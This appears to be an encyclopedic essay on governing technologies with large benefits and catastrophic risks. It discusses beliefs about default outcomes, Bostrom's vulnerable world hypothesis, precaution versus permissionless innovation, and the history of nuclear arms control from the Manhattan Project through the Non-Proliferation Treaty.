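# Technologies with large benefits and catastrophic risks: beliefs about their default outcome and how these shape governance

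## What a default outcome is and why it matters for governance

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Export law uses the term more narrowly, for goods and know-how with both civilian and military applications, such as a rocket that can carry a weather satellite or a warhead. The Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, gave farmers cheap fertiliser and armies the raw material for explosives. Most dual-use technologies do limited harm even when misused. A few carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths, up to human extinction. Nuclear fission is the standard example, and people now argue most about engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

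The default outcome of a technology is what would happen if society added no rules or institutions specifically for it. How society should govern a technology with large benefits and catastrophic risks depends a great deal on this outcome. Two people can agree on how good the technology could be and how bad the worst case is, and still want opposite policies, because one expects ordinary institutions to cope and the other does not.

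Those who believe in benefit by default think that ordinary markets, law and learning from mistakes are enough for the technology to turn out well. They may still think it can do harm. Early electrical wiring, for example, burned down many buildings, and the insurers who had to pay for the fires did much to make it safer. Those who believe in catastrophe by default think that the technology ends in disaster unless people take exceptional measures. This belief leaves room for a good outcome, since people may take the measures and the measures may work.

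Some people may also think the default is undetermined, meaning that neither outcome is expected and the result depends on choices made along the way. This differs from being unsure what the default is, which assumes that events are already heading toward one outcome and makes more research the obvious remedy. People who think the default is undetermined believe the direction is still open, so they will care most about early decisions about who builds the technology first and under what rules.

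### Bostrom's urn

The best-known account of catastrophe by default comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, for mixed or moderately harmful ones. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people did not check the colour of the balls before drawing them. They also cannot un-invent a technology once they have invented it.

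His main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could have kept quiet, but others would have had the same idea. A government could have closed the physics departments, but every expelled student would have wondered why. Sooner or later the secret would have got out, and among millions of people able to destroy a city, some would have done it. The physics of nuclear weapons, rather than any policy, ruled this history out.

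The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly rejects.
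2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way of solving coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than a billion people, far more than the "millions of deaths" that make a risk catastrophic as the term is used here.

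Different parts of the default condition make different technologies dangerous. Easy nuclear weapons would be dangerous because policing is weak, and a handful of people willing to cause mass destruction would be enough. A weapon that rewarded whoever struck first would be dangerous because global governance is weak, and even states with normal motives would feel pressed to use it. Weak global governance also matters in a third scenario, a much worse version of global warming, where millions of people each do something slightly damaging and profitable. Bostrom adds a case that better coordination would not prevent, an experiment with a hidden flaw in its safety calculations. He points to the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb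 would not contribute.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The remedy he describes has drawn the most criticism. He argues that general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, and he sketches a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He says the hypothesis gives one reason in favour of such powers, concedes that they could entrench tyranny, and does not say which consideration is stronger. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, accepts that the urn holds black balls but overstates his position by reading him as advocating worldwide surveillance.

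A more basic limit is that the hypothesis is about technology as a whole. If it is true, at least one ball in the urn is black, but it doesn't identify which one. A person could fully accept the hypothesis and still believe that nuclear power, gene editing and AI each turn out well by default.

### What the baseline contains

The main objection to the idea of a default outcome is that nobody has ever observed one. Every society in which inventors work already has courts, police and insurers, and inventors usually want to avoid being killed by their own work. A claim about what would happen without governance therefore means little until someone specifies which of these constraints would remain.

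The two camps specify the default differently, but both include law in it. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst and the leading defender of leaving innovators alone, remarked in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that people on his side rarely call for abolishing any law, programme or agency, and mostly mean that governments should not rush to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a recent defence of the same position, describes it as a "jurisprudential allocation of burdens" and denies that it is hostile to law. These writers therefore expect things to go well in a world with a great deal of law. Bostrom's default condition also includes law. He stresses that anarchy is a matter of degree and that even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. He argues that the law we have is too unreliable at preventing harm from certain inventions, though it may still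 be good enough for nearly all the others.

The definition used here meets part of the objection. It keeps general law, such as contract, negligence and criminal law, and removes only the rules made specifically for the technology. But the line between general and special rules changes over time and differs by industry. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine, and that requirement is now as ordinary as contract law. A new piece of software faces almost no special rules. Leaving a technology to existing rules therefore means strict control for the medicine and very little for the software. Forecasters do better when they name the baseline and specify what it includes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in repeated rounds, tied its ratings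 of catastrophic harm to a scenario called "Business as Usual".

A harder question is whether the default should include precautions that people would take anyway. If a technology starts to look dangerous, engineers will add safeguards and governments will pass laws. If the default includes those reactions, it is simply a forecast of what will happen. If it excludes them, it describes a world that no one will ever observe. These reactions also make beliefs about the default hard to test. When society takes precautions and no disaster follows, one side credits the precautions and the other concludes that the danger was never there. Both explanations fit the absence of a disaster, so choosing between them requires evidence of what the precautions did and how close disaster came.

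### Who has to prove what

Beliefs about a technology's default outcome affect policy mostly by influencing who bears the burden of proof. This matters little for a mature technology, because both sides have plenty of evidence, but when a technology is new, the evidence is so thin that whichever side bears the burden tends to lose.

People who expect a technology to be beneficial by default put the burden of justifying restrictions on those who want them. This view fits with liability after harm, under which a firm can sell what it likes but must pay damages to the people it injures. The prospect of paying gives the firm a reason to be careful, and courts can rule on the facts of a real accident. This works as long as the firm can pay. A company worth one billion dollars that causes a trillion dollars of damage can lose only the billion, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it far too little.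 A large enough catastrophe might also leave no functioning courts to hear the case.

Someone who expects catastrophe by default will require developers to show that the technology is safe before going ahead. If nobody yet knows how to show that, the requirement leads in practice to a moratorium, which is an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research or deployment. If no evidence could ever be good enough, it leads to a ban.

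Licensing before use also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it sets a standard that developers can meet, as makers of aircraft and medicines regularly do. It appeals to people who think the default outcome is undetermined, because the regulator decides while the decision can still change the result, and can attach conditions. A strict licensing system also makes the developer prove the case again whenever something changes. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives the example of DO-330, a standard for the software tools that aircraft makers use, under which earlier approval lapses unless someone makes a positive case that it still holds. It notes that AI developers work under the opposite presumption, with a deployed system counted as valid until something goes wrong.

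### Precaution and permission

Two general rules apply these beliefs to all new technologies. The older is the precautionary principle, which grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and now appears in different versions in at least fourteen international documents. The Rio Declaration of 1992 provides only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. One can accept that without expecting disaster from any particular technology. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, is much stricter and states that an activity should not proceed where people do not fully understand its possible harm. The Wingspread statement of 1998, from a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. These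 strong versions make most sense to someone who expects harm unless shown otherwise.

The best objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argues that the strong principle leads to no decisions, rather than bad ones, because every option carries risks. Approving a drug may harm patients who take it, and refusing it may harm patients who need it, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids both. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and miss others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, faces the same difficulty with technologies that might help against climate change. Doing nothing may itself be catastrophic,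 so it is unclear which choice is precautionary.

The law professor Noah Sachs replies to critics in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He argues that the principle neither calls for the elimination of all risk nor ignores trade-offs, and that by shifting the burden of proof to firms, it makes them research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. Todt and Lujan (2014) add that critics are wrong to assume that innovation falters wherever regulators are precautionary. Sachs's answer seems right, but it turns the principle into a rule about who must produce the evidence, and somebody still has to weigh that evidence. Sunstein's objection is also weaker when one of the possible outcomes is far worse than the other. If the worst result of going ahead is extinction and the worst result of waiting is ten years of slower growth, then "avoid the worst" favors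 waiting.

The opposite rule is permissionless innovation, which Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defines as the view that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with problems if and when they develop. Anyone who wants to restrict an invention must make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm. Thierer takes his argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned in 1988 against "trial without error". On this argument, people learn by trying things, so if they must know how something will turn out before they try it, they can't try anything, and hazards that new inventions would have removed go on killing people. Thierer's example is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene against vitamin A deficiency, and which activists and regulators delayed.

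The best objection to this rule is that trial and error works only if we survive the errors. Bostrom's paper makes this objection, although he does not aim it at Thierer. He warns that technology policy should not simply assume that the world can manage any downside after an invention has been made public. Governments need time to agree that a problem exists, negotiate, build institutions and bring in the holdouts, which can take decades. Protection may have to be in place much sooner than that after everyone can see the danger, or even before they can see it.

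Thierer leaves room for such cases. In *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019) he accepted outright bans where a risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic, and found licensing by aviation and drug regulators easier to justify than bans. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2022) he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for threats that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The later list drops "highly probable", which matters because a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is not highly probable, yet few people would dismiss it. It keeps "immediate", and Bostrom's point about timing is an objection to that condition. The exception brings the two camps closer than their slogans suggest. Sunstein also agrees that even a low risk of disaster can justify spending money on prevention. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which technologies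 fall under the exception, and therefore about their default outcomes.

### A worked example

A simple example shows how much policy depends on the default outcome. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 100 if it goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it ends in disaster. Regulation lowers the value of either outcome by 20 and cuts the probability of disaster by four fifths. Suppose first that the probability of disaster without regulation is 10%. The expected value, or the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. Regulation reduces the probability to 2%, which raises the expected value to 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 20 = 58. A society that holds this belief should therefore regulate the technology. Even forgoing the technology, which has a value of 0, would be better than leaving it unregulated.

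Now suppose that the probability is 1%. The expected value is 89 without regulation and 77.8 with it, because the rule costs 20 and achieves only a small reduction in an already small risk. The regulation, the benefit and the loss are the same as before. A ban is worth zero whatever the probability, because it gives up the benefit and removes the risk.

| Probability of disaster without regulation | No regulation | Regulation | Ban |
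|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 77.8 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 58 | 0 |
| 50% | −450 | −30 | 0 |

With these numbers, regulation is better than no regulation once the probability of disaster exceeds about 2.3%, and a ban is better still above about 36%. Regulating when the true risk is 1% loses 11.2, while failing to regulate when it is 10% loses 68. Someone unsure which of these two risks is the true one should therefore regulate if they give the higher one at least about a one-in-seven chance. This supports a sensible version of "better safe than sorry", but it also counts against hasty bans, because banning the technology when the true risk is 1% loses 89.

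The results also depend on how well the regulation works. If it cut the risk by only a tenth, then at a 10% risk the expected value with regulation would be −19, worse than without it. So a person can expect a technology to lead to catastrophe and still oppose a particular law. The size of the loss matters as much. If it were 10,000 instead of 1,000, then even at a 1% risk the technology would be worth 59.8 with regulation and −1 without it. Expected value also treats an unrecoverable loss as merely a large number, unlike the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that never stakes the whole fortune.

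People who think the default is undetermined will object that the table starts from a single probability, as if it were a fact about the technology. They think the probability depends on what developers and governments do next. People who accept a single probability still have to estimate it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a factory fire from thousands of earlier factories, but a technology that could kill millions has no such record, so the number people put in the first column is largely their belief about the default.

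## The atomic bomb and the failed plan for international control, 1945 to 1949

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. They also feared that if the bomb worked as planned, other countries might build their own and the race might end in war. A few people could settle the question about the atmosphere by calculating the physics, but the outcome of a race depended on what governments would do, and that depended partly on what they expected from each other.

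### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, later the scientific director of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, led a small group of physicists studying whether a fission explosion could set off fusion in heavy hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that a bomb would produce temperatures that had never occurred on earth. Nitrogen nuclei in the air, or hydrogen nuclei in the sea, might then fuse, and the heat might make neighbouring nuclei fuse in turn, spreading the reaction around the planet. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind.

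The physicists did the calculations at once and concluded that it could not happen. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the first bomb test, credits Emil Konopinski with showing this. Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report.

Burning air would gain energy from fusing nuclei and lose it as radiation. Electrons in a hot gas radiate when they pass close to a nucleus, and the radiation would escape through the transparent air. The fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every direct hit between two nuclei caused a reaction, that each reaction released 17.7 million electron volts, a high figure, and that all this energy stayed where it was released. The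 calculated losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

No bomb could heat enough air to anywhere near that temperature, so the planet's safety did not depend on the factor of 1.6 alone. The hot region would need a radius of more than 50 metres, because in a smaller one the reaction products would escape before giving up their heat. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

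The three physicists still saw a "distant probability" that some less simple kind of burning might keep itself going, and they thought further work highly desirable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds their argument convincing but points out that they gave neither a probability of catastrophe nor any result from which a reader could calculate one.

Ord is less satisfied, because wartime secrecy ruled out external review and the physicists wanted the bomb to work, which made it easier to believe good news. He suggests that a second team should have analysed the problem independently, and that a "red team" should have looked for the strongest reasons to stop. Scientists with more time and knowledge still got the yield of the Castle Bravo test badly wrong, so he doubts that the chance of a serious mistake in 1942 was below 1%. The comparison is a little harsh,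 because the Bravo designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, while the ignition calculation combined pessimistic assumptions. But an overlooked reaction could invalidate either calculation, and an outsider is most likely to notice one.

Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world, though his colleagues already considered the question settled. This was an unusually easy case because the default outcome was a fact of nature that did not depend on what anyone believed or did. Once the physicists had established that outcome, this particular risk needed no governance.

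### The fear of an arms race

The bomb project had begun because scientists thought Germany might build a bomb first. Otto Frisch, who co-wrote the memorandum that launched the British programme, later explained that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists were probably working on it too. Some were, but they never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Ord thinks the race was reasonable given what the scientists knew, and that a German bomb was a serious possibility even in hindsight.

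By 1944 some of them had begun to apply the same reasoning to the Soviet Union. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviets about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises the memorandum Bohr wrote for Roosevelt, which warned of an arms race, presented international control as the only way out, and called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. Bohr did not explain how countries would check on each other, in what order they would act, or what would happen to existing weapons, all questions that later negotiators had to face.

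Churchill refused to consider the idea because he opposed any concession to the Soviets. Ord argues that, in hindsight, the plan had little downside, because Soviet spies were already getting the secrets that Bohr wanted to share. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb's implosion design. Churchill did not know about the spying. Ord concedes that it is unclear whether the plan was a good idea given the information available then, or how much it would have done to prevent the Cold War.

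The most systematic early statement of the danger was the Franck Report, written for the Secretary of War in June 1945 by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck. They argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for long, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts, and that buying up uranium would not work either. Without an agreement, they expected a nuclear arms race to begin the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated, and thought other nations might need only three or four years to catch up. They believed that every country would want to avoid such a race, but that mistrust stood in the way of an agreement. A surprise attack on Japan would deepen that mistrust, so they proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the world's nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

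A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender and reluctantly concluded that there was none. Teller, arguing the opposite of Franck, thought that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible it was and so improve the chances of peace. Ord presumes that both effects were real but does not know which was stronger.

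The Franck group expected catastrophe by default, but they also thought a few early decisions would have an outsized effect. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada shared the expectation of catastrophe by November 1945, when they declared that the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", that no adequate military defence existed, and that no single nation could keep a monopoly. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had already advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

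### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government needed a proposal for it. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that gave the task to five consultants. Their leader was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

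The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise. Most of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb, so a country could do nearly all of it legally and then decide to build one. Inspectors would have to judge intentions at every stage from the mine onwards. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 of them, and they would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They could not look for a type of factory they had never heard of, so they would need to know as much as the people they were inspecting. The consultants doubted that anyone with that much knowledge would take such a dreary job, and compared the likely recruits to Prohibition agents.

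The Acheson-Lilienthal Report described the political problem as worse than the technical one. As long as countries could legally run dangerous plants, each would build up capacity as a reserve and suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

Their alternative depended on a lucky fact of physics. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be useful for making a bomb, but only with uranium to start from. Rich deposits of both seemed to occur only in special geological conditions, so one organisation might be able to control them all. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or concentrated uranium-235, and making a weapon out of it. On this test, four kinds of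 activity were too dangerous for nations to carry out:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

A new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would do all of this itself. It would own or lease the ore wherever it occurred in useful quantities, and own the refineries, stockpiles, enrichment plants and large reactors. Nations and private firms would keep everything else, mostly under licence, including medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power stations that used "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel with something added to make it unusable in a bomb.

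Ownership made enforcement much simpler. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what the ore was for, as they would if nations could mine it for peaceful purposes. The Authority would also do its own research so that its staff would recognise new routes to a bomb. The prospect of developing atomic power and new medical treatments would attract better people than police work could. This was one reason the consultants, who expected such benefits, did not want to suppress the technology altogether.

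The line between safe and dangerous activities was the plan's weakest technical point. The consultants knew that a determined country could remove the denaturant, but thought this would take a large effort. They estimated that fuel diverted from one power station would yield a small number of weapons only after two or three years. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the kind of denaturing the plan required is not technically possible, although people at the time believed it was. The error was large because about half of all atomic power was supposed to come from these "safe" stations. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues more broadly, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, that the technology does not determine where such lines fall, and that most later proliferation crises were disputes about where to draw them. The consultants partly anticipated this, since they expected the line to move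 and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also considered what would happen if a country seized the Authority's plants on its territory. A UN guard could offer only token resistance. The report therefore proposed keeping stocks of bomb material small and spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that other countries would still have similar facilities after a seizure. It estimated that the aggressor would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. The plan could not make atomic war impossible, but a race to build bombs would start openly rather than in secret, and other countries would have a year's warning.

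The transition to international control was the hardest part of the plan. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, and the United States could keep making bombs until some later stage. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the opening talks might shorten a rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would keep its advantage because the existing plants were on its soil. The consultants left the exact timetable to diplomats because they thought it affected only whether nations would accept the plan, not whether it would work. They gave too little weight to acceptance, which was most of the problem between rivals. A Soviet official could see that foreign geologists would arrive near the beginning and that the United States would give up its bombs near the end.

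### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman's administration chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. He opened his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch kept the idea of an Authority but made important changes. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he made them because he wanted to look like the plan's author rather than a messenger, to reduce the risk to the United States if the scheme failed, and to protect private business.

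The consultants had relied on clear warnings, after which other countries would respond. Baruch's best-known change was to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. He also said that no country should be able to escape punishment by using its veto in the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union relied on that veto because it was usually outvoted at the UN. Baruch further insisted that a survey of Soviet uranium resources come first. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn Soviet secrets early and could still withdraw before giving up much. Baruch was only partly to blame for this, as the consultants had also put raw materials first.

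Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | The Authority does it | Private firms do it, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
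| First major step | International control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on atomic weapons |
| End of the American bombs | At a later stage, which diplomats would negotiate | At a late stage | Within three months |
| Response to violations | Warning signals, then action by other countries | Swift punishment without a veto | Penalties under each country's own law, with the veto intact |

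Baruch mainly attacked the Security Council veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be the threat of war, and countries could threaten war whatever the Council decided. The timetable mattered more, because each side wanted the other to give up its main protection first, which was the bomb for the Americans and secrecy for the Soviets.

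In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Talks continued while the American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The test ended the monopoly that the United States had been offering to give up. It also ended the chance to create a central atomic authority, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum essay. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and later agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty were made when several states already had the bomb.

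### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that both governments wanted to avoid an arms race, as they said, but each was more afraid that the other would gain an advantage while the agreement was taking effect. The proposals fit this explanation closely. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The American consultants could see why it might look that way, having written that other nations' only security against the bomb was America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own.

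If this explanation is right, a fairer timetable might have helped. An earlier plan, which American diplomats took to Moscow in December 1945, allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. That could have let both sides make concessions at the same time, but neither Baruch nor Gromyko proposed anything like it.

The other explanation is that the offers were never sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviets also wanted propaganda, and as much information about the American programme as they could get. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon, Stalin had ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet project after the Potsdam Conference of 1945, and neither country slowed its work during the talks.

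"Never" is too strong, though. The events of late 1945 are better evidence of this than the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a congressional study from the 1970s, in which American politicians call their own country's plan an "early, serious attempt". James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, had taken a hard line on the bomb, but he came round to cooperation when he found that having it did not help him negotiate with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to the creation of the UN commission. Then, in February and March 1946, while the consultants were finishing their report, a Soviet spy ring was exposed, the Soviets missed a deadline in Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

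The two explanations also reinforce each other. A government that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to make an offer the rival might accept, and good reason to make one that looks generous when the rival refuses. Fear seems to explain what was in the offers, and insincerity seems to explain why nobody tried hard to improve them. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan would have failed even without some of the causes. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one, so any confident account of Stalin's motives is suspect.

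Estimates of how long the American monopoly would last probably also mattered. Trading it for a system of control that might work made more sense if it would last only four more years than if it would last twenty. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within "five to twenty years", and the surprise at the Soviet test in 1949 suggests that many American planners had been counting on more time.

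The pessimists of 1944 and 1945 were right that the American monopoly would be short and that arsenals would grow without an agreement. The monopoly lasted four years. But the speed of the Soviet programme depended partly on what the Americans did. In 1943 the programme had about 20 scientists. It grew after the Americans had shown that a bomb was possible, and it used secrets that spies had taken from Los Alamos, so the American project helped to bring about the race that its scientists feared. The pessimists' most important prediction, that such a race would end in atomic war, was still untested when the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949.

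## Nuclear weapons since 1949: predicted disaster and the record

From 1949 two hostile states had the bomb, so people could see whether an arms race would end in atomic war, as predicted. By early 1960 Britain and France had also tested bombs, and both superpowers had hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Many well-informed people expected a nuclear disaster within years.

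### The forecasts and what happened

Few people predicted nuclear disaster as confidently as C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent 20 years as a government official. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech to American scientists, he argued that an agreement to stop nuclear tests would carry some risk, but that the alternative was certain disaster. He predicted that without an agreement, the arms race would speed up, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within "at the most, ten years". He based this on statistics, reasoning that if enough states make enough of these weapons, some will explode through accident, folly or madness.

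President Kennedy was more worried about the number of nuclear states. At *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, he defended the slow talks on a test ban by saying that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that counts the world's arsenals. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the four that had them when Kennedy was president. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. However, American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966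 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium.

Kennedy's and Snow's forecasts were both conditional, and both men wanted to prevent what they predicted. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Kennedy's forecast therefore holds up fairly well as a warning that people acted on. Snow's is harder to defend, because he considered a test ban only a token first step, and the arms race he wanted to stop continued, with the number of warheads rising from about 20,000 in 1960 to about 70,000 in 1986.

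His statistical argument also didn't establish how soon an explosion would happen. If the chance of one never falls below some fixed level, it will happen eventually, but the timing depends on that level. For Snow to be 95% sure of an explosion within ten years, the risk had to be about 26% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without one would be less than one in a hundred million.

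### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main attempt to prevent the world of 25 nuclear states that Kennedy had warned of was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to more states or groups. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise not to build or acquire one, and to accept inspections. In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

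Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. Any member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, carries out the inspections. They work much like a financial audit:

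1. A country declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out.
2. Inspectors visit, compare the accounts with the plant's own records, and count, weigh and measure the material.
3. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved it.
4. If material is missing and the country cannot explain why, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

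Inspectors aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb before the country could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA sets this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore check nearly bomb-ready material about once a month and ordinary reactor fuel about once a year.

This arrangement lets nations run dangerous plants themselves, much like the scheme that the American consultants unanimously rejected in 1946. Some of their fears came true. An audit can find a discrepancy in what a country has declared, but it reveals little about what the country has hidden. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member with a clean record, had run a large secret programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that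 lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs for traces of uranium and plutonium. The consultants had also worried that a country could do most of the work for a bomb legally and then decide to build one, and the long dispute over Iran's enrichment plants is about this risk.

Even so, inspection, which they thought would break down in general mistrust, has been routine for most countries for half a century. It helps that most members don't want a bomb and want their neighbours to believe that.

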